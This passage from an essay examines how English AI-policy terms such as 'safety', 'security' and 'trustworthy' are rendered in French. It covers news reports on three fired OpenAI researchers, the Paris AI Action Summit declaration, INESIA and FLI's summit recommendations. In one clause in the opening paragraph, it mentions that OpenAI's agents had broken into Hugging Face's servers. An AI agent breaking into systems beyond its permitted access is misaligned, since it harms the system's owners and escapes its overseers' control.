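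The French tech site Numerama was less careful. Baba Aissa (2026), *« OpenAI n'est pas une entreprise normale »*, uses *chercheurs en sécurité* in the headline. In French technology news, *un chercheur en sécurité* is normally a "security researcher", someone who looks for flaws in software. The site also tagged the article *cyberguerre* ("cyberwar"), the name of its cybersecurity section. The tag may only reflect the fact that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers that summer. But a reader who saw only the headline and the tag could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had fired three cybersecurity experts.

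The quotations were harder to translate, because a journalist can't freely add words to them. According to Chan, Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Noovo Info's *OpenAI assure que les trois chercheurs n'ont pas été licenciés pour avoir sonné l'alarme* (2026) renders this as *pour avoir fait passer la sécurité avant les intérêts à court terme d'OpenAI* and attributes the line to the researchers' joint letter. Out of context, the French could describe employees who guarded company secrets too zealously, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI accused the researchers of.

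Noovo Info handled OpenAI's reply better. The company denied that the firings were about "safety concerns". The article puts *inquiétudes sur la sécurité* inside the quotation marks and *de l'IA* just after them, which clarifies *sécurité* without altering the quotation. The opening paragraph avoids choosing between *sécurité* and *sûreté* by saying that the researchers had raised concerns about *la gestion des risques*, "the management of risks".

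*Sûreté* might not have made these articles clearer. *Chercheurs en sûreté* would have prevented the confusion with cybersecurity, but many readers would not have known what these researchers do, and some might have thought of airport screening. In a news story, a short explanation works better than either noun alone.

### Everyday French, an industry or the EU?

In everyday French, the clear translation of "safety" on its own is *sécurité*. Speakers also use *sécurité* for "security", so everyday usage doesn't help with translating "safety and security".

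People who want AI companies to meet strict standards cite both aircraft and nuclear reactors, but the two industries' conventions lead to opposite translations. Software is a more direct comparison, because AI models are software and the people who protect them from intruders already call their work *sécurité* or *cybersécurité*. That is a good reason to keep *sécurité* for "security" and use *sûreté* for "safety" whenever a text needs both.

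EU texts carry legal weight, but their French versions are inconsistent in how they translate "safety". In the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a "safety component" is *un composant de sécurité*. In the code of practice, which helps companies comply with that law, "safety" is *sûreté*. A lawyer who follows EU usage will therefore need both words.

The choice therefore depends on whether the text has to separate safety from security. A newspaper or campaign group seldom has to, so *sécurité de l'IA* is better for its readers. For a regulation or a company's risk policy, which must make the distinction, *sûreté et sécurité* in the EU code's sense is easier to apply consistently, because the established term *cybersécurité* already uses *sécurité* to mean security. The drawback is that the same field has different names in the newspaper and the regulation. CeSIA could fairly object to that,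 as could anyone who came to AI from aviation. Writing *sûreté (safety)* at the first mention would remove most of the ambiguity.

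## The words used around the Paris AI summit

The French government used neither *sécurité* nor *sûreté* in the title of the AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, so it did not have to choose between them. The series had begun in November 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park, in England. "Safety" was dropped from the title before France took over, when the second meeting, in May 2024, was named the "AI Seoul Summit". That meeting's declaration still included the word "safe" in its title, the Seoul Declaration "for safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

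France, which co-chaired the third meeting with India, called it the *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* ("summit for action on AI"). The English title, "AI Action Summit", could in theory refer to actions by AI systems, but the French preposition *sur* ("on") makes it clear that AI is what people act on. The Ministère du Travail's *Engagement en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025), a pledge about AI at work, instead uses *Sommet d'action*, which is closer to the English.

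The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance. Safety came under trustworthy AI, called *IA de confiance* in French.

### "IA de confiance"

*Confiance* means "trust", and *de confiance* describes somebody or something that people rely on, as in *un homme de confiance*, a right-hand man. French officials use *IA de confiance* for "trustworthy AI", though *digne de confiance*, "worthy of trust", is a more exact translation. The longer phrase makes it clear that the system has to deserve the trust, while *IA de confiance* could also mean an AI that people merely believe is reliable.

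The shorter phrase is very common in official French. A briefing from the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères describes France's position on AI as *inclusive, durable et de confiance* ("inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy"). The phrase is also older than the summits. The EU published guidelines for *une IA digne de confiance* in 2019, and Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for industry, was running well before Bletchley. So officials didn't invent this vocabulary in 2025 to push "safety" aside, though they may have found it convenient for that purpose.

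A press release from the summit's first day shows how much the vocabulary could cover. *Découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025), from the state investment programme France 2030, presents the results of 35 AI projects. One group of results is headed *L'IA à la française, plus sûre, plus responsable, plus ouverte, plus inclusive*, "French-style AI, safer, more responsible, more open, more inclusive". It includes a ranking of the *sécurité* of AI systems for use in high-risk settings and a deepfake detector, but also two projects that have little to do with being *plus sûre*, an energy rating for AI models and a sign language translator.

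According to the same release, 15 of the projects support *une IA durable et de confiance*, partly by measuring how reliable AI systems are. Reliability is trustworthiness in the strict sense. But the projects also aim to strengthen the *acceptabilité* of AI in the sectors furthest from it, which is about persuading people. A government can pursue both aims honestly, and reliable systems should be easier to accept, but a good advertising campaign can also raise trust without making any system safer.

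The word *confiance* was still in use in June 2026, when the research institute SystemX announced *Confiance dans les Systèmes d'IA* ("Trust in AI Systems"), a four-year successor to Confiance.ai. According to SystemX's *IA industrielle et responsable* (2026), the programme will develop methods and tools on about ten industrial uses of generative and hybrid AI. These are meant to add to the work of the European Trustworthy AI Association, whose English name uses "trustworthy" rather than "trust".

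### The declaration in English and French

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit's final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Although France hosted the summit, the president's office marked the French text as *Traduit de l'anglais*, "translated from English" (Élysée, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive*, 2025). By 7 February, EU delegations had an English text "to be adopted" (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). Closing the first day, Emmanuel Macron promised "just a few words in French" and then switched to English (transcript in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

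The Canadian government issued its own French translation, CNW's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), so the same English adjectives have two official French versions. The English in the table comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's website.

| English | Élysée | Canadian government |
|---|---|---|
| safe | *sûre* | *sûre* |
| secure | *sécurisée* | omitted once, then *sécuritaire* |
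| trustworthy | *digne de confiance* | *digne de confiance* |
| open | *ouverte à tous* ("open to all") | *ouverte à tous* |
| Trust and Safety | *la confiance et la sécurité* | *la confiance et la sécurité* |

Both translators chose *sûre* for "safe", as nearly any French writer would, but they translated "secure" differently. *Sécurisée* ("secured") is the less risky choice, because *sécuritaire* is odd here in both Quebec and France. A Quebecer would probably read *sûre, sécuritaire* as "safe, safe", while a reader in France might associate *sécuritaire* with law-and-order politics. In the other list, the Canadian translator wrote only *éthique, sûre, digne de confiance*, omitting "secure", perhaps because it seemed to repeat "safe".

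The French noun for "safety" does not match the adjective for "safe". Safe AI is *sûre*, but "AI safety" is *la sécurité de l'IA* in both versions, and neither contains the noun *sûreté*. The international report prepared for the same summit had come out in French only weeks earlier with *sûreté* in its title.

The French version also changed the meaning of "open". In English, "open" AI may mean models that anyone can download and modify, and the declaration elsewhere favours "open AI models". *Ouverte à tous* suggests access for everybody. The translators may have moved "for all" from the end of the English sentence, where it makes little sense, to follow "open".

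*Alignement* does not appear in either French version. The English uses the verb "align" twice, both times in an ordinary diplomatic sense. Where participants wanted to "align" their governance efforts, the French has *harmoniser*, and where actions were "aligned with" sustainable AI, it has *compatibles avec*. Both choices are good French, and they leave nothing out, since the English does not mention alignment research.

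The Élysée's version is less warm than the English original in one place. In English, the signatories "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the Canadian translation uses the equally warm *nous saluons*. The Élysée's version has *nous soulignons* ("we underline"). But the same sentence calls those summits *déterminants* ("decisive"), where the English has only "essential", so it is poor evidence that the French wanted to play down Bletchley.

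### INESIA in English

Ten days before the summit opened, France announced a state institute with *sécurité* in its name. It is the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, or INESIA. The minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, said it would help people understand AI models and so build trust in them, according to Indiplomacy, a site on diplomacy. The government created no new legal entity for it. INESIA brings together four existing bodies:

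- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national computer science institute;
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a team of technical experts who assist the state's digital regulators.

Two government bodies jointly run INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which belongs to the economy ministry. According to LNE (2025), INESIA's tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulation. LNE itself has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, from language processing to robotics.

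LNE calls INESIA the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security" in English. CeSIA, which also has *sécurité* in its French name, translates it as "Safety". Both choices are defensible. A defence secretariat and a cybersecurity agency naturally think of security, and the government's announcement mentioned national security. But testing whether a model is reliable is safety work, and INESIA was set up to join what was then the international network of AI Safety Institutes. LNE keeps "Safety" in the network's name.

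The confusion is greater in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), an English article from the agency that promotes French universities abroad. It describes INESIA as an institute for assessing "the security of artificial intelligence", then for "the evaluation and safety of AI", and then for "assessing and securing" it. Campus France also says the network promotes "security, inclusiveness and trust", while LNE, evidently working from the same official phrase, says it promotes "safety, inclusivity and trust".

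The prime minister's introduction to the government AI plan *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) presents INESIA as a way to *créer la confiance* ("create trust") and as *une première en Europe* ("a first in Europe"). This is true only if Europe means the EU, because Britain had opened its institute in 2023.

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on crime and national security. In everyday French the change is almost invisible because *Institut de la sécurité de l'IA* translates both names. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By February 2026 the network had also dropped "safety" and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. INESIA, whose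 title puts *évaluation* first, kept its name, which matched the network's new name better than its old one.

### Why the agenda grew

The organisers had a reasonable case for a broader summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries, most of which have no company building the most advanced models. Their governments had more immediate questions about jobs, electricity and access to the technology. The declaration records the first discussion of AI and energy at one of these summits and commits the signatories to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

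Under the theme on work, organisers similarly wanted people to understand AI systems and *leurs usages* ("their uses") well enough to anticipate the effects on jobs and education, according to a summit handbook by AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. They also wanted employers to use AI for productivity and well-being at work. In the introduction to the government's AI plan, the prime minister argued that AI must not be a subject only for *tables rondes entre spécialistes en algorithmes* ("round tables among specialists in algorithms"), and that workers and unions should help decide how to regulate it.

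The idea of trust linked these aims to safety. According to Campus France, the summit was to establish "a framework of shared trust" so that people could benefit from AI. The economy ministry similarly argued that supporting innovation had to go together with anticipating its risks. On this account, safety remains one of several things people need before they will use AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted more continuity with Bletchley. It published its French recommendations, *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA* (Bello, 2025), on 6 February. FLI thanked Macron for the emphasis on action and used his three headings, science, solutions and standards, but focused on safety. Under science, it called for a common understanding of the global risk from AI, *principalement le risque de perte de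 contrôle* ("mainly the risk of loss of control"). Under standards, it called for a firm political commitment to new safety standards worldwide.

Bello also proposed practical steps, such as a live demonstration of dangerous AI capabilities and a joint test of one advanced model by two countries' safety institutes. Bello wanted companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul to publish their plans in time for outsiders to examine them, and suggested that future summits have two tracks, one on governing general-purpose AI and the other on wider public benefits. FLI therefore objected to letting work and energy crowd out safety, not to discussing them.

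In FLI's French, "safety washing", making a company look safer than it is, becomes *blanchiment de sécurité*, with the English beside it. *Blanchiment* is the word for money laundering, so the French phrase is harsher than the English and not very clear without it. The proposed red lines include *la volonté de puissance*, presumably for "power-seeking", an AI system's tendency to acquire more resources and influence than its task needs. An educated French reader will take this as Nietzsche's "will to power". The recommendations also use *aligner*, but for bringing EU rules into line with the Seoul commitments.

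An earlier dispute concerned the government's AI commission, whose co-chair, Anne Bouverot, became Macron's special envoy for the summit. The government had asked the commission to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a summary by the French research data centre CASD. The commission delivered 25 proposals in March 2024. Fourteen experts and five organisations backed a counter-report, which has a section on the strategic use of language.

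The English edition of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) gives some support to this kind of complaint. One of the first headings in its introduction says that AI "is nothing new", and the next describes it as "a range of digital tools". Both are reassuring, and "tools" leaves little room for alignment, because people don't usually think of tools as having goals. But the heading after that calls generative AI a major turning point, which doesn't play down its importance. The commission also had a mandate to make France a leader, so it would have written about ambition whether or not its members wanted to distract anyone from the risks.

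The wording of the Paris declaration is similarly mixed. In the Élysée's version, *sécurité* and *confiance* appear four times each, so trust did not replace safety, although two of the uses of *sécurité* refer to what the earlier summits had done. The word *risques* appears once, for risks to the integrity of information. The declaration does not mention loss of control or red lines, and the signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments from Seoul. These omissions support FLI's complaint better than the summit's title would, since governments could have made binding promises at an "action" summit just as well as at a "safety" one.

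It is unclear from this why the drafters left these things out. They may have thought the risks exaggerated, wanted investment, or needed a text that 60 very different signatories could accept. The American position was clearer. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain, which also refused to sign, complained that the declaration did too little on national security.

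### From "action" to "impact"

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the "AI Impact Summit", in French *Sommet sur l'impact de l'IA*. The change from "action" to "impact" moved the focus from what governments do to how AI affects people. In French, the word also sounds faintly administrative, because an *étude d'impact* is the assessment a developer must produce before building a motorway.

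The organisers arranged the work under seven themes, which they called "chakras", after the centres of energy in Indian tradition. CeSIA used the word in the title of its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). One theme was "Safe and Trusted AI". "Trusted" is weaker than the "trustworthy" of the Paris declaration, since people can trust a system that does not deserve it. Translating the theme as *une IA sûre et de confiance* loses this difference, because *de confiance* can mean either "trusted" or "trustworthy".
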